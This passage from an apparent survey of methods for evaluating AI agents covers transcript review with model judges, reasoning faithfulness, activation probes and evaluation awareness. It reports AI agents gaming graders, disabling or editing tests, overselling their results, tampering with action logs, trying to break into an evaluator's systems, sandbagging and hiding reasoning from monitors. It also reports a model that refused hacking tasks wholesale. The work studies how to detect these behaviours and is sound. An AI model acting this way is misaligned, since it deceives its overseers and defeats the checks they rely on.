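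The Formula 1 checklist has the same problem on a smaller scale. GPT-4.1 lost 16 points for correctly adding five small numbers without a code tool. Gritta and colleagues reply that the step was mandatory, whether or not it should have been, and they admit that writing precise questions that still allow different routes is a "tricky balancing act". Checking the total would be fairer if the rule exists because models make arithmetic errors, but the missing tool call is a real failure if a regulator requires a record of every calculation.

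The usual answer to the objection is to specify what every acceptable run must achieve and avoid, and to leave the route open. *How to evaluate an AI agent when several answers can be correct*, a practical guide by alokrm, suggests writing down five things for each task before writing a reference answer: the starting facts, the required outcome, the permitted variation, the forbidden behaviour and the evidence needed to decide. In the refund test, the agent could look things up in any order, use any wording and offer any alternatives the policy allows. It would not be allowed to call the payment tool or promise money, and a good rating from a model judge should never make up for doing either.

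Im's results give this approach some support. Alongside the model judges, Im tested a very simple program that checked only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent had made one. The program caught all 11 forbidden changes without examining how the agent arrived at them.

That program can't replace a full grader. It would pass an agent that made the wrong change when the task required some change, and it would do no better than the original grader on the refund test. It also requires each task to be labelled in advance as calling for a change or not, and nobody has done this for real customers. An ordinary comparison of end states would normally also catch a forbidden change that stays in the database.

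Constraints on steps are most useful when the end state looks correct, as with the agent that garbled its payment call or one that skips an identity check. Im cites a study of τ²-bench's airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy even though the final database was correct.

Some tasks require steps in a particular order. An airline can reasonably insist that its agent confirm a customer's identity before disclosing a booking, because checking afterwards doesn't undo the disclosure. BMW's rule that an agent must read the architecture before the logs is good advice, but an agent that went straight to the logs and found the right cause would still have done its job. Failing that agent may not matter in a developer's own test suite, where someone can look at the failure and relax the rule. On a public leaderboard, the same rule would lower the scores of good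 agents without most readers knowing why.

A list of constraints allows good routes that the designer didn't foresee, but it also allows unforeseen bad ones. One of these was the shortcut in Hugging Face's graphene task, where a script read off the heights of the peaks without fitting any curves. The script got the expected ratio on all eight tasks, until Hugging Face added a check on the fitted values for each peak.

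## What do transcripts reveal, and how far can they be trusted?

An assertion can only catch a fault that whoever wrote it thought of. To find other faults, such as the script that read off peak heights in the graphene task, someone has to look at what the agent did. A benchmark can produce thousands of transcripts, some of them a million tokens long, so evaluators increasingly have a language model search them, and that model also makes mistakes. Moreover, the reasoning that an agent's model writes in a transcript may not be what led it to act.

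### From an open question to a measured label

Kirgis and colleagues want evaluators to stop asking transcripts open questions such as "did the agent cheat?" and to work through four steps instead.

An evaluator first chooses a validity target, such as whether a score reflects an ability, whether that ability will carry over to real use, or whether the agent did anything dangerous along the way. This choice determines which errors matter. An evaluator looking for deleted databases must not miss any but can tolerate false alarms, because there will be few enough to check by hand. Estimating how much a habit lowers the success rate requires controlling both misses and false alarms, since either can bias the estimate.

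The next step is to confirm that the record contains the information needed to answer the question. In the refund test, nobody can tell whether an agent broke the airline's rules without seeing them, and the harness may not have saved the prompt that contained them. Gaps like this often stop an analysis.

The evaluator then writes a rubric for deciding whether a transcript shows the behaviour. The rubric starts as a general question, and the evaluator refines it into necessary and sufficient conditions while reading examples. People label a balanced sample of transcripts, preferably ones that nobody used while writing the rubric, and the evaluator compares the model judge's labels with theirs. This comparison measures the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged runs that show the behaviour, and its recall, which is the share of runs with the behaviour that it flags.

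Finally, the evaluator relates the labels to outcomes. If nearly all the cheating happened in runs that failed anyway, it hasn't inflated the score. The evaluator can measure how strongly a behaviour is associated with success by computing a risk ratio, which is the success rate of runs that show the behaviour divided by the success rate of runs that don't. If agents that look up the fare rule pass 80% of the time and the others pass 40%, the risk ratio is 2. Looking up the rule may not double an agent's chances, though, because agents may skip that step on harder tasks. Kirgis and colleagues recommend controlling statistically for the task and the model, and making causal claims only with an experiment or something close to one.

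### Half of the airline tasks were faulty

Kirgis and colleagues tried the method on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, using runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time or on which the stronger agents did relatively badly, since a wrong answer key can penalise an agent for being right. For failed runs, two judge models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, received the policy, transcript and answer key and decided whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. The researchers then checked the tasks by hand.

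Twenty-five of the 50 tasks had errors. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy. In eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous. The other eight had a fault in the database, a tool or the grader, such as a cabin upgrade tool that changed the price but not the cabin. The models' mean pass^5 (the chance of passing a task five times out of five) was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 without errors.

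For the two halves to average 20.8%, the mean on the faulty tasks must have been about 1.6%. Agents almost never passed a faulty task five times running, so removing those tasks was bound to nearly double the score. As with the automated audits, the rise itself proves little, and the result is only as reliable as the manual review. That review has some independent support, because a team at Amazon had already flagged 24 of the tasks, and 20 of those were among the 25 faulty ones.

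Even 40.0% may be too high. The rubric excluded every run that the grader had passed, so it could find faults that lower a score but not faults that raise one. It would have missed, for example, the fault that let the silent agent pass 38% of the airline tasks.

The transcripts also showed differences that the scores did not. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to push for something the policy forbids. A judge counted the runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often. The grader would normally fail such a run, because an improper refund changes the database. But it gives the same zero for a harmless mistake, which Gemini 2.5 Flash presumably made more often, and the difference would matter a good deal to an airline.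 Kirgis and colleagues predict that some of these models would do catastrophically worse with hostile customers, which is plausible, though their study had no real customers.

### How often cheating produced a pass

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, searched the transcripts of its own past evaluations for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman sort the cases into two categories. In solution contamination, the agent gets information that improperly reveals the answer. In grader gaming, a form of reward hacking, the agent exploits a gap in the scoring.

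| Benchmark | What the agents did | Category | Runs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles with a secret string to find) | Searched the web for the string or a walkthrough | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a newer version of the code, with the fix in it | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote special code for the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
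| CVE-Bench (CAISI's private version) | Crashed the target server without using the security hole in question | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a search by three model judges. Each judge received the transcript, the original score, the intended solution, and a rubric with examples of what to flag and what to leave alone. Each gave a confidence from 1 to 10, and a case counted if the average was at least 5. People then confirmed every successful cheat. The percentages should therefore contain few false alarms, but they are lower bounds because the judges may have missed cases.

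BenchJack's exploit could pass all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, but in CAISI's transcripts, cheating produced a pass in about 0.3% of SWE-bench runs (five by OpenAI's o4-mini and two by o3). The flaw had almost no effect on these scores because the agents hardly used it or any other. On CVE-Bench, the effect of cheating was nearly five points, which could easily change a ranking. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so neither figure can be assumed to hold for current agents.

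Failed attempts were much more common. CAISI reports that all 14 models tested on Cybench tried to guess the secret string on at least one task, some of them in most of their attempts, and no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, agents edited test files that the harness restores before grading. These failed attempts don't affect whether the score is sound, but they are important evidence of how an agent behaves when it gets stuck.

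Some of the cheating broke no stated rule. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that its instructions didn't forbid agents from looking up Cybench solutions online or require them to use the specified vulnerability on CVE-Bench. CAISI has since added both rules and now runs its coding tests offline.

Developers don't yet do this kind of review consistently. According to *Every Model Cheats* (2026), most published cybersecurity evaluations report plain pass rates. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic excluded cheating runs from its software engineering scores but did not do the same for its cybersecurity scores.

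### Agents that never attempted the task

Transcripts can also show that a score is too low. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed 6,390 transcripts for *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*. They came from nine anonymous models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, which each made ten attempts at each of 71 hacking puzzles.

About 30% of the runs by one model, B4, were around 800 messages long. In those runs, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually submitted this apology as an answer, and it called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The grader recorded these refusals as failures to solve the puzzles. AISI concluded that it could not tell whether B4 was able to solve tasks it had never attempted.

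Other models had less obvious problems. Three called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages. They tended to stop working and either write long summaries or ask an absent user for help. Two reasoning models hardly reasoned, although AISI had set their reasoning effort to "high". AISI didn't rerun the tests with these faults fixed, so nobody knows how far the scores would have risen.

AISI's researchers first noticed these problems by reading a sample of failed runs. Simple counts then showed how common they were. A plot of transcript lengths showed how many of B4's runs were refusals, and a tally of tool calls supported this. Counting is quick and avoids errors of interpretation, so it makes sense to do it before using a judge model.

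### How accurate are model judges?

A judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it has to look for. In the guide *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), Dubois, Zorer and colleagues from AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations built a judge to spot refusals in hacking tests. A keyword search had missed many refusals because models word them in different ways. On 400 labelled transcripts, the judge reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.998 out of 1. Only one researcher on the project labelled the transcripts, which the guide describes as acceptable for something as clear-cut as a refusal.

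Judges have more trouble when the evidence is spread over a whole run. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three judge models with human annotators on 200 runs by coding agents. The judges agreed well with people on whether the agent had misused files, damaged its environment or exhausted its resources. They struggled to decide whether it had followed its instructions, which required tracking all the actions in a long log and working out their combined effect. A good list of criteria may help. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, a judge that read whole runs and marked each criterion separately agreed substantially with human annotators on 128 runs.

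Reward hacking is harder to judge than a refusal, because whether an action counts as cheating depends on the rules. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), judges looked for reward hacks and for statements that revealed them. The judges agreed with human labels in 88% of comparisons, while the two human annotators agreed with each other in 93%. The judges' precision was 0.91 and their recall was 0.86.

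Those figures are good, but they come from a sample in which about half the items were positive. They imply that the judges wrongly flagged about 10% of the negative items. At that rate, most flags will be false when cheating is rare, so CAISI's practice of confirming every flag by hand is essential.

Adding a second model as a judge can improve accuracy very little. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether agents take planted shortcuts, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict on 93.6% of runs. On 25 difficult cases that people also labeled, each model matched the human label 19 times (76%). When the two models agreed, they matched it in 18 of 23 cases (78%), which is hardly better. These cases were deliberately hard, so 78% is not an estimate of overall accuracy, but the result suggests that two models can make the same mistake.

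People disagree about hard cases as well. When Kirgis and colleagues compared their own review of the τ-bench tasks with the Amazon team's, the two agreed on 41 of 50. Measured against the Kirgis review, the judges rarely missed a faulty task but flagged many sound ones:

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 24 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
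| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

If GPT-5 alone had judged which tasks to remove, the benchmark would have lost 12 sound tasks and kept two faulty ones. Using it for a first pass before a manual check would have saved the reviewers some work at little risk.

Recall is the harder of the two to measure, because checking it means reading runs that the judge has cleared. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for customer transaction agents, criticizes most research for testing whether judges rank answers as people do rather than measuring what they miss. Im cites a 2026 study by Mohammadi in which judges found only 45% of the defects in runs with a correct final answer. These misses are worrying because the grader has already passed those runs, so nobody will find a defect that the judge misses too. Dubois and colleagues therefore tell evaluators to include unflagged transcripts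 in the sample that people label.

Dubois and colleagues list other known faults in judges, which can favour longer outputs and outputs from models similar to themselves. Judges also sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript, start doing the agent's task instead of grading it, or miss evidence in the middle of a long text. Asking for quotations, splitting up long transcripts and rerunning the judge all help. A new judge model needs new validation, even with the same rubric. There is still no good rule for how many transcripts people should label. Dubois and colleagues labelled a quarter of theirs, following an earlier METR project.

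### What the transcript leaves out

Even a careful judge can fail if it has only the transcript. *BenchShield* (2026) asked a model whether each run was a reward hack, giving it the task description, the agent's transcript and the outcome, but not records from outside the agent's container or evidence of how the reward was produced. The model was right 36.4% of the time. It missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs as hacks.

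*BenchShield* concludes that a transcript alone doesn't contain enough signal. But a judge guessing at random would have been right about half the time, and this one did worse, so the transcripts must have misled it. Perhaps some agents visibly tried to cheat without affecting their score, while others benefited from a flaw in ways that looked like ordinary work. *BenchShield* used further evidence to assign its labels. The grader's code shows which attempts could have affected the score, the outcome record shows whether one did, and the environment's configuration shows whether the agent had the opportunity.

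CAISI had a similar experience on a smaller scale. Its judges struggled to tell from a transcript whether the agent had passed, so CAISI gave them the score too. They also mistook legitimate solutions for shortcuts, but became significantly more reliable when given the intended solution for comparison. Clearer task rules also reduced false alarms. Benchmark developers can make transcripts easier to judge by providing reference solutions in a consistent format, perhaps only on request to keep them out of training data.

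Agents may also interfere with the record. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face tried to tamper with records of their actions. Evaluators must therefore keep those records where agents can't alter them.

Time and money limit how much evaluators can check, though less than they used to. If AISI's 6,390 transcripts averaged 10,000 words each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than two working years to read them all. AISI paid about £300 to have a model check 90 of the longest transcripts for ten kinds of statement, or 33p per transcript for each kind. At that price, searching all 6,390 for one kind of statement would have cost at most about £2,100. The judge model read one message at a time, which proved more reliable than reading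 whole transcripts, and skipped the tested models' private reasoning. AISI checked a few of the results by eye but did not measure the judge's accuracy, so the price excludes the human labelling needed for proper validation.

### Does written reasoning show why an agent acted?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which can be very revealing. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent asked to convert a set of tests. It noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user, with a green tick, that it had converted the tests. Zhang and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, had judges search 8,600 real coding sessions for behaviour like this. Of the sessions from a public dataset, 1.8% contained a severe case of overselling success and 1.9% a severe case of weakening review or monitoring without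 permission. In Transluce's own sessions the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%, so they depend heavily on the user, the model and the task.

Often, however, models don't mention the act in question in their reasoning. For AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), a model judge searched the transcripts of hacking tests for actions outside the task's scope or against its rules. As mentioned earlier, all five models cheated, though nobody had told them to. Each model did 475 runs, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). AISI treats the cheating rates as lower bounds because its judge may have missed cases.

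AISI then looked at what the models wrote around each prohibited act, leaving out two models whose full reasoning it couldn't read. The models often didn't mention the act. Claude Opus 4.7, which chooses when to reason, rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that broke the rules. In another case, a model wrote about whether a step would be cheating, then took it anyway.

Questioning the models afterwards was also inconclusive. They did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI acknowledges that some may have misunderstood the rules, and a model that believed an action was permitted would have no reason to call it wrong.

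The judge could still find these cases because the transcript included the tool calls, regardless of the agent's stated reasoning. In the most striking case, AISI had accidentally made the task impossible, and the agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert, which provided a record that the agent had not written. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected its published results. No one could claim more than that, because the evidence comes from the same manual reviews and judges that might miss cheating.

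Omission is only one way reasoning can mislead. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) distinguish three ways reasoning can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test.

| How the reasoning misleads | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model has already settled on an answer and writes a justification afterwards | Add a cue that changes the answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
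| The model needs the extra writing in order to compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Alter or remove parts of the reasoning, and see whether performance falls as it should |
| The model encodes information in its choice of words | Paraphrase the reasoning, and see whether performance falls |

In the refund test, for example, an evaluator could add a note that a senior clerk had already refused the customer. If the note makes refusals more common but the agent's reasoning only ever cites the fare rule, the reasoning leaves out part of the cause. Someone reading a single transcript wouldn't notice the omission, because the fare rule may still be a good reason to refuse.

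No single test detects all three failures. Davies and Bearman audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish about their models and found that none reports a full set of tests. Anthropic keeps finding some unfaithful reasoning in its own audits, but less in more powerful models. Google DeepMind, by contrast, says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than the company's earlier models, though its reasoning is still legible. The companies use different tests, so these statements aren't comparable.

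OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the most detailed recent measurements. OpenAI gives Astra a task and then has another model, the monitor, judge some aspect of how Astra handled it. For instance, researchers might add a hint, and the monitor has to judge whether the hint influenced Astra's answer. The monitor sees either Astra's reasoning alone, its actions and final answer alone, or all of these. OpenAI scores the monitor on how often it correctly answers yes and how often it correctly answers no.

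Monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. But Astra's reasoning helped them less than the reasoning of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. When OpenAI compared reasoning of the same length, much of the gap disappeared.

Astra's reasoning was still misleading in some tests. In a set of health questions called Patient Opinion, a change the researchers introduced shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale, as in the imaginary refund test. In impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code cleanup, where its predecessor had called it a way around the rules. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment, and a mild euphemism is weak evidence of intent. But a monitor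 that depends on the wording can miss the workaround whether or not the concealment was deliberate.

Monitors that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra than with its predecessor. Part of this was a real gain, since Astra's final answers to the Patient Opinion questions cited the influence more often, even though its reasoning concealed it. But in one test where the models leaked confidential figures, the better score wasn't a real gain, because it came from Astra hiding the figures less skilfully.

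An evaluator can learn more from what an agent's reasoning contains than from what it leaves out. If an agent writes that it is about to disable a check and then does so, that is good evidence that it knew what it was doing. If its reasoning contains nothing suspicious, the agent may be innocent, or it may have acted without writing down why. The next step would be to examine the model's activations.

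### Is reading transcripts necessary?

Kirgis and colleagues argue that an evaluation of an agent isn't credible without transcript analysis, and they answer three objections.

One objection is that a properly built benchmark wouldn't need transcript analysis. The reply is that nobody can foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer and agents more capable, and experience supports this. BenchJack broke benchmarks that had passed a careful checklist, and CVE-Bench's developers didn't discover that agents had improper access until suspiciously many had succeeded. But once a transcript has exposed a fault, the developers can usually repair the test code, which removes that fault from the ordinary score. The reply therefore makes a strong case for reading transcripts whenever a benchmark or a model is new, but a weaker one for analysing every run of a mature test.

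Another objection is that only results count, so an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a lucky shortcut may not survive a small change in the scaffold or the environment. They are right about the purpose of a benchmark, but a transcript can only suggest that a success is fragile. Testing this directly means changing the scaffold or environment and running the agent again. Outcome tests could also have found the difference between GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, given enough tasks with pushy customers and a separate count of improper refunds, but the transcripts made it possible to find the difference in existing runs.

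Kirgis and colleagues give the example of an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly. No outcome test can detect that the agent considered deception, and a transcript reveals it only if the agent wrote that reasoning down.

The last objection is that model judges bring back the original problem. Their verdicts need checking, as does whatever checks them, and reading long transcripts is expensive. Kirgis and colleagues respond that looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model can be a poor agent and a competent judge. The refusal judge supports this for narrow questions. *BenchShield* shows how badly a judge can do on a broader question without the right context. In practice, evaluators can end the chain of checks with a sample labelled by people, provided they accept that careful people will disagree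 on some of it.

They also claim that reading a few transcripts closely is worth more than additional runs. That is probably true of a new benchmark, where a few transcripts may reveal a broken tool, but it can't be true of rare disasters, which are likely to appear only in additional runs.

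## What do a model's internal activations add?

An agent in the refund test may decline without writing any reasoning. An evaluator with white-box access can then look in the model's activations for signs that the agent applied the fare rule, or was being careful because it recognised a test.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of often several thousand numbers, called activations, for each token. The model computes its next token from these activations, so anything that influences what it does next must pass through them, even if it never appears in the written reasoning. But a single number in the list rarely means anything on its own.

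### Probes

To build a probe, a researcher needs texts with known labels, for example 1,000 conversations in which a customer asks for something the policy forbids and 1,000 in which the request is fine. The researcher runs the model on each text, saves the activations from one layer, and fits a formula that predicts the label. The usual choice is a linear probe, which computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

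Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for forbidden requests and close to 0 for the others, and it doesn't change the language model. A simpler method averages the activations for each group and uses the difference between the two averages as w.

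The training texts determine what the probe detects. If every forbidden request in them came from an angry customer, the probe may have learned to detect anger. Such a probe would do well on more conversations from the same source but badly on forbidden requests from polite customers.

Researchers often report a probe's AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score negative examples higher than positive ones. AUC doesn't depend on how common positive examples are. This makes it convenient for comparing probes, but a probe with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms in practice.

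When bad runs are rare, most of a probe's flags can be false, as with the model judges in the last section. Suppose that an agent misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 runs, and that a probe catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It flags 18 bad runs and 49 good ones (5% of 980). Of the 67 flagged runs, only 27% are bad. In general, if a share π of runs is bad, the probe catches a share r of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

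precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

If the agent misbehaved in only one run in 1,000, fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct.

The probe in this example would be useful for choosing which runs to read, since a person could find 18 of the 20 bad runs by reading 67 runs instead of all 1,000. But a flag alone would be a poor reason to fail an agent, because 49 of the 67 flags would be false alarms. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.8%. Two bad runs would also remain among the 933 that nobody read.

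### Sparse features

A probe can only look for something that the researcher has already thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to describe the model's activations as a combination of features from a very long list, with only a few features active at a time. It computes

z = φ(Wh + b),

where W has one row of weights for each feature and φ sets most of the results to zero. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild h from z. Training favours an accurate reconstruction that uses few features.

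Because few features are active at once, each one often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as passwords or legal language. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, often with a language model's help. The name is a guess, so a feature called "passwords" may also respond to other things.

### Reading a tool decision before the agent acts

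At each step, an agent either calls a tool or answers from what it already has. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) tried to read this decision from the model's activations before the agent acted. They work at Barclays, a bank, where an agent might do something that can't be undone, such as placing a trade or sending a client an instruction.

Tatsat and Shater used two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, and agent runs recorded in an NVIDIA dataset. They cut each run off just before a step and averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens. One probe predicted whether the correct next step was a tool call. Another classified the next tool call as low risk (looking something up), medium risk (writing a file) or high risk (logging in, sending messages or running commands). They trained both probes on sparse features, and then on raw activations for comparison.

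| Accuracy on new steps from the same dataset | GPT-OSS, raw | GPT-OSS, sparse | Gemma, raw | Gemma, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this step need a tool? | 81.8% | 75.3% | 81.0% | 71.4% |
| How risky is the tool call? | 94.0% | 90.3% | 96.3% | 88.5% |

The raw activations gave better predictions than the sparse features every time, presumably because the sparse features leave out some information. Tatsat and Shater still prefer sparse features for monitoring, because an auditor can see which ones set off a warning. The features that best predicted tool use in GPT-OSS had labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language". These labels give some idea of what the probe responds to, but they do little to explain why the model would call a tool.

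The risk figures are less impressive than they look. In the GPT-OSS test of sparse features, 876 of the 987 tool calls were low risk, so always predicting "low" would have been right 89% of the time. The raw probe was much more useful. In its own test, it caught 64 of the 83 high-risk calls and wrongly flagged 8 others.

It is also unclear whether the tool probe detects what the agent is about to do or only what the task requires. Its labels came from the correct next step, not from what the agent did. Across 760 tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe had signalled the need in about 75% of those cases. A monitor could use such a signal to pause the agent. But the probe also caught 74% of the steps that needed a tool in the ordinary test, and the similar rates suggest that it detects what the task requires. The model may have registered the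 need without acting on it, or the probe may have picked up cues in the request. A classifier given the same text without the activations would help to settle this, but Tatsat and Shater compare their probes with outside monitors only qualitatively.

They then tested the probes, without retraining, on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use with a different format. The sparse tool probe for GPT-OSS was correct on 87.7% of steps, which they take as evidence that it transfers. However, Gemma called a tool at almost every step, whether or not one was needed, and was right 87.6% of the time, so a probe that always answered "yes" would have done about as well. The risk probes agreed with the labels on only 44% to 53% of steps. In a share-trading example, the GPT-OSS risk probe rated all five steps as high risk, including a request for account information.

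Tatsat and Shater also tested which features the probe relies on by setting some of them to zero. For GPT-OSS, removing the ten most important features reversed the probe's prediction in four of ten steps. For Gemma, removing 200 reversed it in only one of ten. The model never ran with those features removed, so, as Tatsat and Shater acknowledge, the experiment does not show whether the model relies on them too. The most common objection to probes in general is that a model can carry information in its activations without using it.

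### Do internals tell more than asking the model?

An evaluator who finds something useful in a model's internals might have learned the same thing by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues designed a benchmark to separate these two sources of information. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from 2024, to follow hidden yes-or-no rules.

Each rule was a decision tree that depended on one to four of ten fields. In one scenario, the model had to judge whether a request violated a policy, given fields such as the user's trust score and the level of oversight. A rule might be to answer yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk estimate is above 70. A third of the copies learned to explain their rule correctly, a third had no training in explanation, and a third learned to cite irrelevant fields.

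Zhong and colleagues tested each method by giving a language model ten inputs, the copy's answers to them, and one kind of information from the method, then asking it to write down the rule. Another language model used that rule to predict the copy's answers to 90 other inputs. For the black-box method, the researchers began the copy's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let the copy finish the sentence.

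| Information added to the ten examples | No training in explanation | Correct explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The copy's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
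| None, but a program searches for matching decision trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Gradients measure how much the answer would change if a field changed slightly, and relevance patching is a refined way to trace each field's contribution. The logit lens converts the model's intermediate activations into the words they make most likely, and circuit tracing follows the connections between features. Most of these figures have a margin of error of about two points, so small differences mean little.

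When the copies explained themselves correctly, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box method. When they gave misleading explanations, asking them worked worse than using the examples alone, while gradients and relevance patching improved accuracy by about three to four points. The other white-box methods didn't reliably help in any of the three conditions.

The last row of the table somewhat weakens the case for using internals. The program in that row had only the ten examples and the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree, yet it nearly matched relevance patching when the explanations were misleading. An evaluator couldn't count on this advantage with real models, which may not follow small decision trees, but part of what the white-box methods gained was available from the examples.

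Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let D be the ten examples, V the copy's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the copy's answer to it. For an evaluator who makes the best possible use of the evidence,

gain in accuracy from W ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. If the tool reveals nothing new, the gain is zero, however interesting its output looks. Real evaluators don't make the best possible use of their evidence, of course, so a tool might help them just by presenting known information more clearly.

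To find out why most of the tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores that some of the tools gave each field. With relevance patching, whether a field was part of the hidden rule explained more than half of the variation in its score. With the logit lens, being part of the rule explained about 2% of the variation, and the field's identity explained 47%. The logit lens was picking up what the input was about, which was already clear from reading the input.

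Relevance patching helped more when the evaluator had less information. With three examples instead of ten, it added about ten points when explanations were missing or misleading. It also helped more with finding the right fields than with predicting answers, because an evaluator who knows the fields still has to guess the thresholds. An AI research agent then ran 78 experiments over about 25 hours to try to improve the method, and gained one or two points.

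*AuditBench* (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to confess when asked. An investigating agent then tried to uncover the behaviour with different sets of tools. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools that used other models to generate varied prompts. Some tools produced good evidence when tested alone but didn't help the agent, so finding a signal is not enough if the investigator can't interpret it.

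Black-box methods did worse in an auditing game that the UK's AI Security Institute ran in 2025. One team trained several models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and another team tried to identify them. The black-box methods failed because the underperforming models imitated weaker models convincingly. Probes looked more promising, but they responded to harmless behaviours that the first team had trained in, and the second team couldn't reliably tell which models were underperforming. Further training on a single correct demonstration restored a model's hidden ability, which requires access to the weights but doesn't require reading activations. This training also improved some of the models that weren't deliberately underperforming, so improvement alone didn't prove that a model had been.

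These results suggest that when a model's words or behaviour reveal the answer, prompting is easier than reading its activations and works at least as well. Activations are most useful when the model conceals something.

### Does good behaviour depend on recognising a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. If an agent declines forbidden refunds only when it recognises a test, its score overstates how well it will behave with customers.

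Evaluators can ask a model whether it thought it was being tested, search its reasoning for remarks about tests, or read its activations. The results can conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the AI Security Institute's tests of two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the earlier Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. An evaluator who only searched the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

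Remarks about tests can also become more common for reasons that have little to do with awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports about 30% more such remarks from that model than from Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model worded them.

Anthropic has looked for awareness in activations since Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, when it found that sparse features related to evaluation awareness became dramatically more active on alignment tests during training. Such features only show that a model may have recognised a test. To find out whether this affects behaviour, Anthropic uses steering, which changes the activations while the model runs. Let v be the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that describes a test and on a similar prompt that doesn't. Replacing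 h with

h′ = h − αv

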